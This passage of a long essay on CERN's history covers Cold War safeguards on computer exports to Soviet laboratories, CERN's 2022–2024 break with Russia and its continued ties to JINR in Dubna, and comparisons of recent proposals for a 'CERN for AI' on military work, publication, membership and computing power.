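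- At the most sensitive sites, company employees stayed for years. They had a good chance of noticing unfamiliar users or a machine that was unexpectedly busy every night. But a maintenance engineer could not necessarily tell what a program was for. Code that follows neutrons through a detector's shielding can look much like code that follows them through a bomb.
- Reports on computer time could show that the total did not fit the laboratory's known workload. They were much less useful against someone who gave a weapons calculation the name of a physics experiment.
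- "Core data dumps" were records of the computations, which the buyer had to hand over to the local US embassy for American intelligence to analyse. They were the best way to catch a disguised program, though only afterwards, and only if an analyst recognised it.
- Sellers limited the spare parts on site. This detected almost nothing, but it gave the West a way to respond, since a large computer would gradually break down without spares. It could not undo a calculation that had already finished.
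- Export officials could demand a smaller machine if the proposed one was too powerful for its stated purpose. This did not detect anything either, but it left less spare capacity to divert.

The Soviet Union accepted such terms in 1971 "without demur", according to a report in *Science* that Daniels quotes. This was surprising, because by Daniels's account it did not accept foreign nuclear inspectors on its territory until 1986. It probably made the exception because it badly wanted the computers and the suppliers could refuse to sell them. A country that can build an equivalent machine may be less willing to accept inspection.

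### From a physics laboratory to a truck factory

The arrangement at Serpukhov became the model for American policy. *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the processing speed limit for simplified licensing of computers from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials would review more powerful machines case by case and allow them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

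The memorandum's attachment, in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), lists the safeguards. The buyer had to sign a statement promising to use the computer peacefully and allow access to it. The seller had to visit monthly, or quarterly for less powerful machines, to check that the computer was still in its authorised place and being used for its approved work. Nixon also ordered a study of which safeguards were "effective and economically feasible", so the government was relying on these measures before it knew how well they worked.

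Sellers disliked having to police their customers. IBM had qualms about asking its resident employees "to engage in surveillance". At CoCom, the German delegate calculated that five years of monthly visits would cost about 5% of a typical system's value, and the British delegate calculated that ten years of quarterly inspections would use up the whole profit. The Americans replied that this was "not a cost issue but a security issue".

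Even so, the system allowed several large sales. IBM sold the Kama River truck plant a computer that ran at 44 million bits per second, about the same as Serpukhov's British machine and more than three times as fast as the best Soviet one. The airline Aeroflot bought an American reservation system. Both agreements called for resident engineers for three years, monthly reports on computer time, and monthly inspections with no end date. In 1975 Britain and the United States revised the Serpukhov safeguards to match these terms.

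The Soviet travel agency Intourist wanted two IBM computers of the same model that Kama had bought. In September 1975 the United States refused, concluding that it could not adequately safeguard so large a system. Intourist settled for a smaller model, which received a licence a year later. The agreement required IBM's representatives to stay for at least three years, and until at least 75% of the computer's capacity was being used for the stated work. That left up to 25% for other work, the same share that the panel on Serpukhov had been willing to tolerate.

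### The Cyber 76

In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell a far more powerful computer, the Cyber 76, to the Soviet weather centre in Moscow. The centre was one of three main processing sites in the United Nations' global weather network, and its forecasts were consistently worse than American ones, mainly because its computer was too small. American forecasters would have benefited from better Soviet data, but the US military used the Cyber 76 to design nuclear weapons, guide missiles and break codes.

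Control Data offered more safeguards than any earlier seller. Two of its employees would live in Moscow, and one would hold the only copy of an operating system the company had modified for this machine. The computer would stop if anyone tried to run other system software on it, and staff in the United States would monitor it over a communications line.

A group of 26 government computer experts rejected the plan in June 1976. They reported that no safeguard for this computer was technically viable or economically feasible. They argued mainly that a user could get a strategically important result by splitting a forbidden calculation into pieces lasting 100 milliseconds each, which no monitor would detect.

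Control Data called this reasoning "specious". It calculated that stealing just ten hours a month in such pieces would take 12,000 jobs a day, which would be easy to spot in the machine's records. It also said that nuclear work for the US government needed the equivalent of 450 hours on a Cyber 76. At ten hours a month, that would take nearly four years.

Daniels contrasts the concern over milliseconds with the earlier tolerance of 25% and attributes the change to the decline of détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers. Politics surely played a part, but so did the power of the Cyber 76. It processed 723.5 million bits per second, about 16 times the rate of the British computer at Serpukhov. By this rough measure, a quarter of the British computer's capacity equalled only about 1.5% of the Cyber 76's, or 11 hours a month. An engineer who might well notice physicists losing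 a quarter of their computer time could easily miss a loss of 1.5%.

Control Data still seems to have had the better argument about detection. One short job might go unnoticed, but 12,000 a day would stand out in the records unless someone had falsified them. Splitting a long calculation into tiny pieces would also require storing the intermediate results somewhere. The government's case is stronger if a much smaller amount of secret computing could have helped a weapons programme.

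The Commerce Department refused the licence on 23 June 1977. Time put the computer's price at $13 million and reported that President Carter had first favoured the sale and then had second thoughts.

### Skills and smuggling

By then the Defense Department had a broader objection. In February 1976 a panel under Fred Bucy, a senior executive at Texas Instruments, published a report on export controls. The Bucy Report argued that Soviet programmers and technicians who used a large computer would learn skills that they could take to military projects. Inspectors watching the machine could not prevent that.

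In their 1966 embargo list, British officials had already warned manufacturers, in bold type, to take great care when technicians or students from communist countries visited their factories or trained there. CERN's work with Serpukhov depended on this kind of training, though skill with a particle separator had less military use than skill with a large computer.

The Bucy panel also doubted that companies would report violations by their own customers. Neither the panel nor Control Data knew of any case in which the Soviet Union had broken a computer safeguard agreement. This is weak evidence that the agreements worked, because small diversions were the hardest to detect and the sellers had little reason to look for them.

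Someone who wanted an American computer for military work could also avoid the safeguards entirely by buying it through a middleman. The CIA file includes extracts from a draft US government study of 51 suspected export violations. Nearly 80% of the cases involved illegal activity in Western Europe, and the study concluded that most diversions took place there, after the goods had left the United States under a valid licence. In those cases, no engineer went with the machine to monitor its use.

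## CERN's break with Russia and its ties to Dubna, 1991–2026

When the Soviet Union broke up, physicists were already travelling mostly from East to West. CERN was planning the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Russia had nothing comparable, and Russian physicists came to Geneva to help build it. JINR signed a cooperation agreement with CERN in 1992. According to CERN Courier's *CERN and JINR sign new agreement* (2010), its protocols covered the collider and three of the four main detectors. Russia signed its own agreement with CERN in October 1993.

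The Russian contribution included brass for the calorimeter in CMS, one of the LHC's detectors. The calorimeter measures the energy of particles. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the brass came from more than a million shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stockpiled in the Second World War.

Russia became an observer at the CERN Council in recognition of its work on the LHC. It paid no membership fee and had no vote. *Window to the West* (2024), published by T-invariant, a news site that covers Russian science, reports that Russia applied for associate membership in 2012 and withdrew the application in 2018. Its formal ties to CERN were therefore still limited to observer status and an agreement that came up for renewal every five years.

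These ties survived Russia's first attack on Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and that September the Council made JINR an observer too, as Hryn'ova notes. In April 2019 Russia and CERN signed a new agreement. The head of the Russian delegation called it "a historic document", according to JINR's *Russia and CERN lay the ground for the “new era” of cooperation* (2019). By early 2022 about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, several hundred of them from JINR.

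### The Council's decisions, 2022–2024

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 8 March CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. On 25 March it withdrew CERN's scientists from scientific committees in Russia and Belarus, halted joint events and stopped giving contracts to newcomers from institutes in either country. It also suspended JINR's observer status and took similar steps against the institute. CERN's managers had meanwhile stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff.

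In its resolution of 8 March (CERN, 2022), the Council quoted Article II's exclusion of military work as one of CERN's founding principles and stated that aggression by one country against another was contrary to CERN's values. It did not accuse any Russian physicist of doing military work in Geneva, and Article II does not cover what a partner's government does elsewhere. In its statement of 25 March, CERN explained the measures as an expression of solidarity with Ukrainians and of commitment to "science for peace". Neither text mentions a risk that CERN's technology would reach Russian weapons.

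The United Nations did not require CERN to break with Russia. The CERN Council cited only a General Assembly resolution that deplored the invasion. All 23 CERN member states had voted for the resolution. The Council also noted that CERN would comply with any sanctions that applied. Hof and colleagues nevertheless write that CERN acted in accordance with UN sanctions.

CERN went further against Serbia and Montenegro in the 1990s than it later did against Russia. Following a UN embargo, it shut down data links and ended all cooperation. Natasa Raicevic, a physicist at the University of Montenegro, compares the two cases in a contribution to Albrecht, Ali and colleagues (2023), *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science*. She points out that the UN had not mandated sanctions against Russia and that Russians did far more of CERN's work than Yugoslavs had. She also credits appeals from scientists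 with softening the measures.

In CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council declared in June that it intended to end the agreement with Russia when it expired. The agreement would otherwise have renewed automatically for five years. The Council made the final decision in December 2023. CERN does not publish Council votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. In June 2022 the Council had required votes in favour from two thirds of all members, or 16 of 23. If the same rule applied in 2023, two more abstentions would have let the agreement renew.

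CERN's cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November. CERN (2023) specified that Russians and Belarusians who worked for institutes elsewhere could continue. CERN spokesman Arnaud Marsollier said fewer than 500 people would be affected, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. About 90 had found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

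### Why Dubna kept its agreement

In a separate resolution in June 2022, CERN noted that JINR was an intergovernmental organization with close ties to the Russian government. The Council put off a decision on CERN's agreement with JINR. When it kept the agreement in June 2024, Marsollier explained in Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* that JINR was an international body, much like CERN.

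The voting rule explains the outcome at least as well. T-invariant's sources said that an attempt to end the agreement failed in March 2024 because Germany abstained. In June, according to Meduza, 13 of the 23 members voted to end it, three short of the required two thirds. Swissinfo found that only Hungary clearly opposed ending it. If both reports are right, the other nine members abstained, which kept the agreement in force. JINR's legal status may well have persuaded some of those nine governments to abstain, but it did not persuade a majority of members to keep the agreement.

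The agreement now runs until January 2030. In *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session*, Gianotti (2024) confirmed as Director-General that the March 2022 restrictions remained in place. Existing projects can continue, but there are no new ones, and only JINR scientists who were already involved can take part. Marsollier called the relationship symbolic. This description is hard to reconcile with Physics World's count of more than 300 JINR scientists still associated with CERN.

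Some Russian physicists had hoped to stay at CERN by joining JINR. CERN blocked this by refusing new passes. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre that employed many of these physicists, also forbade his staff to take JINR posts for this purpose and called their return to Russia a "gift".

CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), a summary of the June meeting, lists no decision on Russia or JINR, and no later change was known as of December 2026.

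### The missile makers across the river

Raduga, the bureau that designed the Kh-101 cruise missile, is in Dubna, on the opposite bank of the Volga from JINR. Russia has fired these missiles at Ukraine throughout the war, and one hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. Hryn'ova describes several kinds of link between the institute and the town's arms makers:

- JINR helped to found the local university, and its scientists teach there. Figures from 2009 on graduates hired by Dubna's enterprises show 30% going to JINR and 10% to Raduga. A programme that began in 2023 trains 30 engineers a year for a drone factory in the town.
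- A JINR brochure from 2023 describes a project with an outside company to develop a helicopter-type drone that runs on hydrogen fuel cells.
- JINR reported in 2014 that it had tested detector electronics both in a beam at CERN and on Raduga's test stands, where a military representative supervised. It also listed Raduga as a participant in its shared computing project in 2016.

The training probably matters most to the arms makers, but a university in any town with a missile factory would supply some of its engineers. The electronics test is more awkward for CERN because it connects the missile bureau, Raduga, with equipment that JINR also tested in Geneva, although Raduga was helping the physicists in that test. The drone project is the clearest example of JINR itself developing something an army could use, and it does not seem to depend on anything from CERN.

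Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, told The Times in June 2024 that the agreement gave Russian spies a back door into CERN. He knew JINR well, having been Ukraine's representative there for most of the period from 1997 to 2022, but he was speaking for a country under attack. A week before the Council's vote, President Putin visited JINR with Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, and said that joint work by science and industry was crucial to the country's security. The visit made it harder to present JINR as independent of the Russian state.

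A JINR brochure describes the institute's mission as promoting peaceful scientific and technological progress. Hungary's delegate, László Lengyel, defended the agreement as continuing research that was working well. Alexander Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna who works at the German accelerator laboratory DESY, argues in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues that the risk of passing on dual-use technology is minimal, because Russians who do military work do not publish in open journals. Hryn'ova replies, in effect, that some do both. She says JINR scientists in international collaborations also work on projects with the arms conglomerate Rostec and the security service FSB, and she cites JINR's own brochures and publications, which are better evidence than Glazov's general rule. But one of these projects, a company JINR founded with the FSB, makes explosives and drug detectors,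 which have obvious police uses.

Under the practice Ellis describes, a partner's civilian work must be fenced off from any military work, so JINR's tests at Raduga at least need an explanation. CERN has answered the allegations only in general terms, saying that all its collaborations are peaceful. Ellis wants the cooperation to continue. He signed *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024), which calls for using CERN and JINR to keep individual scientists in contact.

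CERN does not appear to have changed its rule on defence work since the invasion. The changes have mostly concerned which partners are acceptable. In 2025 the European Union banned new contracts with firms in Dubna's special economic zone, but JINR's scientists can still work on projects in EU countries. ZN.UA's *A Quiet Rehabilitation* (2026) reported that Ukraine's allies had not copied its sanctions on JINR, and that JINR would be a "platinum sponsor" of the main international particle physics conference, in Brazil that July.

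### Should physicists exclude their colleagues?

Supporters of the break argue that Russian institutes publicly backed the invasion and that working with them lends respectability to a state at war. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American science exchanges with the Soviet Union and its successors, still believes in such cooperation but thinks it should wait until the war ends.

The main opposition came from the Science4Peace Forum, which physicists from DESY and CERN founded in March 2022. The forum argued that sanctions on science put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt people who had taken risks to oppose the war. CERN Courier's *Council responds to Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reported that almost 200 Russian researchers in CERN experiments had signed an open letter calling for diplomacy. Glazov also warned that young physicists shut out of CERN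 might put their skills to military use. That is a real drawback of exclusion, but it also supports the critics' view that CERN trains people an arms maker would want.

Laboratories and experiments differed in how they treated Russian institutes and authors. DESY banned joint publications with Russian institutes and forbade its scientists to attend conferences with those institutes' staff, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. The big CERN experiments held back their publications for about a year while they argued over how to list Russian authors, then replaced the names of those authors' institutes with a general phrase about cooperation agreements. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, removed every author's institute and identified people by number, so that nobody was singled out.

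The Forum is probably right that excluding physicists did little to influence Moscow, but the Council had said it wanted to show solidarity, which it could do without changing Russian policy. The decisions make less sense as a way of keeping knowledge from arms makers, because CERN cut off people from Russian universities with no known military role while continuing to work with an institute that had tested equipment at a missile bureau.

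### Why 1968 and 2022 ended differently

CERN's work at Serpukhov went ahead after Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The most obvious difference in 2022 was the scale of the fighting. Czechoslovakia's army did not resist, whereas Sher called Ukraine "a hot war". Scale also helps to explain why CERN did not break with Russia in 2014. But the Soviet Union fought a long and very destructive war in Afghanistan from 1979, and the Council agreed during that war, in 1983, to continue the Soviet exchange.

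Location alone cannot explain the difference either. Afghanistan was far away and Ukraine is in Europe, but Czechoslovakia was also in Europe and bordered two CERN members. Scale and location together explain it better, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was Moscow's first war on that scale in Europe since the exchanges began.

Ukraine was also an associate member of CERN, whereas Czechoslovakia had belonged to JINR. The Council mentioned Ukraine's membership in its first resolution, and membership gave Grynyov a place to argue Ukraine's case, though not a vote. Membership probably made that case harder to ignore in 2022, but it had not been enough to stop cooperation with Russia before. Ukraine became an associate member in October 2016 (CERN, 2026), and two and a half years later CERN signed its new agreement with Russia, while Russian forces held Crimea.

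CERN also had much less to lose than in earlier decades. In 1968 it wanted access to Serpukhov's accelerator, and in 1983 it still hoped to use UNK, but by 2022 it had the leading machine itself. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, told Physics Today that replacing Russia's contribution would cost 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, about 0.2% of CERN's present budget, plus 50 million francs for equipment over several years. JINR was building a new collider, NICA, but a physicist involved in it told T-invariant that American and CERN machines had already covered its energy range. Losing experienced people was a bigger problem, and letting the agreement run until late 2024 gave the experiments time to transfer those people's work to others.

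This explains how CERN could manage without Russia, but not why it left, since it had needed Russian machines just as little in 2019. The members' governments had changed their position. By the time the Council first met after the invasion, they had condemned it at the UN, and the European Commission had suspended research cooperation with Russia. Andrei Rostovtsev, a physicist active in Science4Peace, told T-invariant that Council delegates vote as their governments recommend. In 1968, by contrast, no government that could have stopped the Serpukhov work chose to. The size and location of the war probably changed the governments' minds, and CERN's small stake in Russia made it easy for them to act.

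The example of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, suggests that how hard it was to cut ties mattered a good deal. Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). Russia is a full member and supplies parts of the reactor, so European governments cannot remove it simply by letting an agreement expire.

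## Proposals for a CERN for AI, 2017–2026

Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017, when CERN was working with both American and Russian institutes, and he wanted the AI project to be just as international. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he argued that a collaboration on CERN's scale would share its results globally, bring many disciplines together and have enough money for ambitious foundational research.

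Marcus was concerned mainly with progress in AI rather than safety. In *Why we need a CERN for AI*, Hill quotes him as saying that AI "still has a long, long way to go" and describes his view that neither company nor university laboratories were likely to get it there. Many people who later took up the phrase "CERN for AI" worried instead that AI was advancing too fast. According to Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, Marcus has also argued that a CERN-like body could take safety research further than any one company or country.

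Later proposals often have little in common beyond the name. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the most capable models, from a "CERN for AI for Good", which would apply AI to problems such as clean energy and medicine. Proposals for safety research that countries would share, and for a European laboratory that could compete with America and China, have become at least as prominent.

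### Shared safety research

Fischer and Wenger (2019), in *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, came closest to the Cold War idea of CERN. They worried that governments were starting to see AI only as a contest between great powers, and proposed a research hub in Switzerland committed to AI's "responsible, inclusive, and peaceful development and use". They hoped the hub would make a race between a few powerful states less dangerous.

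Switzerland had made similar demands of CERN in 1951, when it had a site that the other governments wanted. The leading AI companies already have their own data centres, so a neutral host has much less to bargain with. Switzerland did later launch the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which GCSP lists among the projects that have drawn on the CERN analogy.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and the ITER fusion reactor. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so they could work on technical ways to reduce AI's risks. It would have a broad membership and make its safety findings public.

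They wanted a different body to build frontier models, a public-private partnership that would spread access to AI. They expected dual-use technology to be a major problem for that partnership, but did not list it among the key challenges for the safety project. In effect, they assumed that safety research is much easier to share than the models, which may not be true of all safety research.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also said that the world will at some point need a CERN for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to coordinate safety research. AGI is a loosely defined term for systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called for a body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. The two ideas are compatible, since the laboratory would do research and the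 inspectorate would check on developers. Hassabis has not published a plan for the laboratory nearly as detailed as the other proposals.

### One project for the most powerful models

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single institution to have a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of a trillion trillion operations. This limit is strict, since Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimate in *CERN for AI* that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about ten times that amount.

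MAGIC would start with models of roughly GPT-4's ability and look for designs it could prove safe. It would make the models more capable only after finding such designs, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would also begin with narrow scientific tasks, such as medical research, before moving to general-purpose systems.

MAGIC would work in secret. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate compartments, and anyone who broke a confidentiality agreement could go to prison. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for the consortium, compares its security standards to those of national security work. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues explain that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest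 models much more powerful.

This is nearly the reverse of CERN's duty to publish. The authors also write that CERN scientists who handle classified information need a security clearance, which is hard to reconcile with that duty. But they propose more open membership than most. They suggest that the United States and China could champion the project, every other country should be able to join, and a neutral place such as Singapore could host it. They concede that letting everyone in could weaken security, and propose broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. A rival power could therefore obey the ban without getting its scientists into the laboratory.

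Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, which he wrote in late 2024 after leaving OpenAI, proposes a coalition of companies and countries that starts small and gradually becomes the leading developer. Its work would go roughly in this order:

1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres, so that nobody can steal or secretly misuse the models.
2. They work together on safety. Companies try to break each other's models, and outside scientists study the most capable ones on site or through special interfaces. The members also agree on how much risk is acceptable.
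3. They pool computing power, engineers and methods to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits, mostly through remote access or weaker versions of the models.

The coalition would be open about its plans and decisions but would keep the model weights secret. It might also divide up knowledge of its training methods so that a defector could not take everything. Brundage suggests that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, might regularly test the coalition's defences. He recognises that this could make the project appear to serve American security policy. The Chinese government would surely be hard to persuade to accept it.

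He wants the United States to lead from the start. Its closest intelligence partners would join early, along with countries important to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long, and hopes every country will eventually take part.

Companies would commit their computing power in small steps. One might pledge 1%, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its pledge to 3%. The exchange between CERN and Dubna also began small. This method suits computing power better than research secrets, because a company can withdraw its computers if a partner cheats but cannot take back a training method it has shared.

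Brundage defines the project as civilian, but military use is among the things he is most unsure about. He considers separate arms control agreements for less advanced AI, and also dropping the exclusion so the project could develop defensive military technology. The second option would require telling defence from attack, which is especially difficult in cybersecurity.

### A European laboratory

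In February 2020, Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reported on the European Commission's plan for a "lighthouse centre of research". Some scientists doubted that a single organisation could handle all the challenges.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, revived the idea in 2024 when she set out the plans for her second term. She promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. Juijn and colleagues quote the promise at the start of their report, which states its purpose as making Europe a global leader in AI innovation.

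Several programmes followed, but no laboratory:

- In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, with €20 billion in EU funding as part of a €200 billion investment from all sources, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, advised the EU to make better use of its existing supercomputing partnership "instead of reinventing the wheel".
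- In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model, which EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, would support with its machines. In June the prize went to a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes the planned result as an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.
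- In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven large AI computing centres, which it hopes to have running by mid-2028, as Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported.
- In October 2026 it launched a pledging scheme under RAISE, a programme for using AI in science. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first donors. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes a new gateway where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise.

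France, Germany and the Commission also planned a Frontier AI Initiative for early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*, the initiative aims to strengthen the EU's competitiveness, sovereignty and security. These aims are reasonable for a government but differ considerably from those of a laboratory that a rival could join.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has produced the most detailed European design. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues at the Centre estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years, roughly eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a Centre article by Reddel and Pataki, calls for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on up to five campuses. A single site in the EU's existing AI Factories programme could afford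 about 5,000.

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a plan for a laboratory. It would study how to make AI reliable and how to interpret what goes on inside a model, then scale up the most promising approaches, build applications and develop hardware. It would have its own teams, but its programme directors could also fund outside groups, as at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The first members would be the EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology.

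CERN needed a new treaty, but the proposal would use an existing provision of EU law to start faster. The institute would also accept money from companies and is expected to work in security-sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. Juijn and colleagues had already listed better responses to cyberwarfare among the benefits. A laboratory with such aims could hardly keep CERN's rule against military work unchanged, unless it distinguished protecting civilian networks from serving an army.

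Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, complained in February 2026 that the Commission had used CERN's name without creating anything like it. They lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and they credit CERN's success to six features:

- a founding treaty between governments
- independence, with public funding only
- both scientific and political delegates on the governing body
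- stable long-term funding
- a single physical centre
- visiting scientists who take their knowledge home

The exclusion of military work and the duty to publish are not among the six. Hoos and Irgens are right that the Commission has mostly funded computers and projects, and has set up nothing with a treaty, staff and site comparable to CERN's. Their history is less convincing, because they present CERN as a way for Europe to master "nuclear physics and atomic technology" and so secure its sovereignty, when the founders left out the reactor. A joint project to build frontier AI for the sake of sovereignty would be closer to that reactor than to an accelerator, and members might well withhold their best people and methods.

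### How the proposals compare with CERN

| Proposal | Purpose | Members | Military work | Publication | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus (2017) | Foundational AI research | International | None stated | Results shared globally | Not specified |
| Fischer and Wenger (2019) | Neutral research hub | International, with Switzerland as host | Commitment to peaceful use | No detailed rule | Not specified |
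| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Shared safety research | Broad, several blocs | None stated | Safety findings public | Its own, plus access to companies' models |
| MAGIC (2023) | Sole developer of advanced AI | Open to all, perhaps led by the US and China | No explicit ban | Secret, with vetting before release | Central secure facility, with a cap on everyone else |
| Brundage (2024) | Joint development of frontier AI | US-led, then allies, later China and others | Civilian, but author undecided | Open about decisions, secret about weights and perhaps some methods | Companies pledge theirs in steps |
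| Von der Leyen's pledge (2024) and later EU programmes | European competitiveness and science | One bloc | No specific rule | Open-source model from one project | EU supercomputers and planned new centres |
| Centre for Future Generations (2024–2025) | Trustworthy European frontier AI | One bloc: EU, EEA and trusted partners | No ban, cyber defence among the aims | Open or restricted by tier | About 200,000 superchips on up to five campuses |
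| Hassabis (to 2026) | Coordination of safety research | International | None stated | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hoos and Irgens (2026) | European technological sovereignty | One bloc: EU and like-minded states | Not among the six features | Not among the six features | Publicly funded central site |

None of the nine proposals repeats CERN's flat exclusion of military work. Fischer and Wenger's commitment to peaceful use comes closest, followed by Brundage's tentative definition of the project as civilian. The omission may not always be deliberate, because someone planning a laboratory for medical research or chatbot reliability might not think a ban was necessary. But several of the proposed laboratories would build systems with obvious military uses, so they need such a rule more than CERN did.

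Only two of the nine proposals, MAGIC and Brundage's coalition, explicitly provide for both the United States and China, and neither has a firm rule against military work. Four others are international in general terms, and the three European plans are for the EU and friendly countries. Most of the proposals could therefore admit a rival in principle.

Chatham House cites CERN's suspension of Russia's observer status in 2022 as a sign that its governance offers some protection against the actions of individual states. This is an advantage for the other members, but a rival government considering whether to join might fear losing access in a crisis, as Boris Vannikov did in 1955.

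### Staff and access to models

Ho and colleagues identified the main practical weakness of their own safety project. It might not get adequate access to companies' models, and taking safety researchers away from those companies might do more harm than good, because people who work beside the developers can see problems early and perhaps stop them. Chatham House adds that researchers may not want to join a public body that is always behind, and that effective testing might require copying a model, which increases the risk of a leak.

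An AI laboratory could ease the staffing problem by borrowing researchers from other institutions, as CERN does, perhaps for a year or two. The Centre for Future Generations would rather attract permanent staff by hiring famous scientists. Reddel and Pataki point out that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

Access to models is harder. CERN owned the accelerators outsiders wanted to use, so it could set the terms. A safety laboratory without its own frontier models would be more like CERN at Serpukhov, which had to offer its hosts equipment in return for access. It would need either something AI companies wanted, perhaps a trusted outside judgement that a model was safe, or a law that made them cooperate. Chatham House notes that the leading companies have promised access to selected researchers, but doubts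 that this will mean much without regulation.

Not all safety research needs the newest models, though. Chatham House mentions interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, as work that may be possible on older models. A new laboratory could also start on openly released models without any company's permission, but it would miss any dangers that appear first in the most capable systems.

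A CERN for AI would miss some dangers even with full access to AI systems. Chatham House argues that certain risks only become apparent once people use a system for a particular purpose, and that technical tests reveal little about its effects on society.

### The risk of speeding up the race

A laboratory that trains frontier models adds a competitor unless it replaces existing ones. It competes for chips and engineers, and it may give rival governments a reason to hurry. This objection applies most clearly to the European plans. Reddel and Pataki wanted their institute to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. They argue that it would avoid the industry's dangerous competition because it would serve society instead of shareholders, but in the same article they describe the project as possibly "the EU's last chance to catch up".

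Judging by its budget, the proposed Centre would have a modest direct effect. It would receive €10–12 billion a year, while the Centre for Future Generations notes that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. A laboratory with about a seventh of one company's infrastructure spending would probably follow the frontier for some time before it could advance it. That makes the European plan less dangerous as an entrant in the AI race, but also less likely to give Europe the independence its supporters want.

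Brundage has a better reply, because his project would bring the leading developers together. A single project with a large lead could take its time over safety, which companies in a close race cannot do. He admits that pooling resources would speed up AI progress in the third step, and that competitors outside the coalition would limit how long it could pause. He still thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than developers scaling up separately with little preparation.

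The coalition could slow down if almost every leading developer joined. If half of them joined, the others would face a stronger rival and have more reason to rush. MAGIC would avoid this problem by banning all other advanced development, but the proposal expressly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible.

The safety project that Ho and colleagues describe would add the least to the race because it would not build frontier models. Its discoveries could still help developers make more capable systems, as the MAGIC paper warns about MAGIC's own research.

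### Inspectors before researchers

Some campaigners for an AI treaty regard a CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that a lack of enforcement and political will is holding safety back more than a lack of research. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to define the risks they would treat as intolerable, but such promises are not binding, and a research laboratory has no power to enforce them. The campaigners therefore want governments to agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, then set up an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

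These campaigners point out that treaties often begin before the technical details are settled. Governments agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985, adopted specific controls two years later and tightened them afterwards. They argue that waiting for a laboratory to perfect AI safety would only delay an agreement. The argument is strongest for people who expect a catastrophe within a few years, because a new laboratory might need that long just to hire staff and install its computers.

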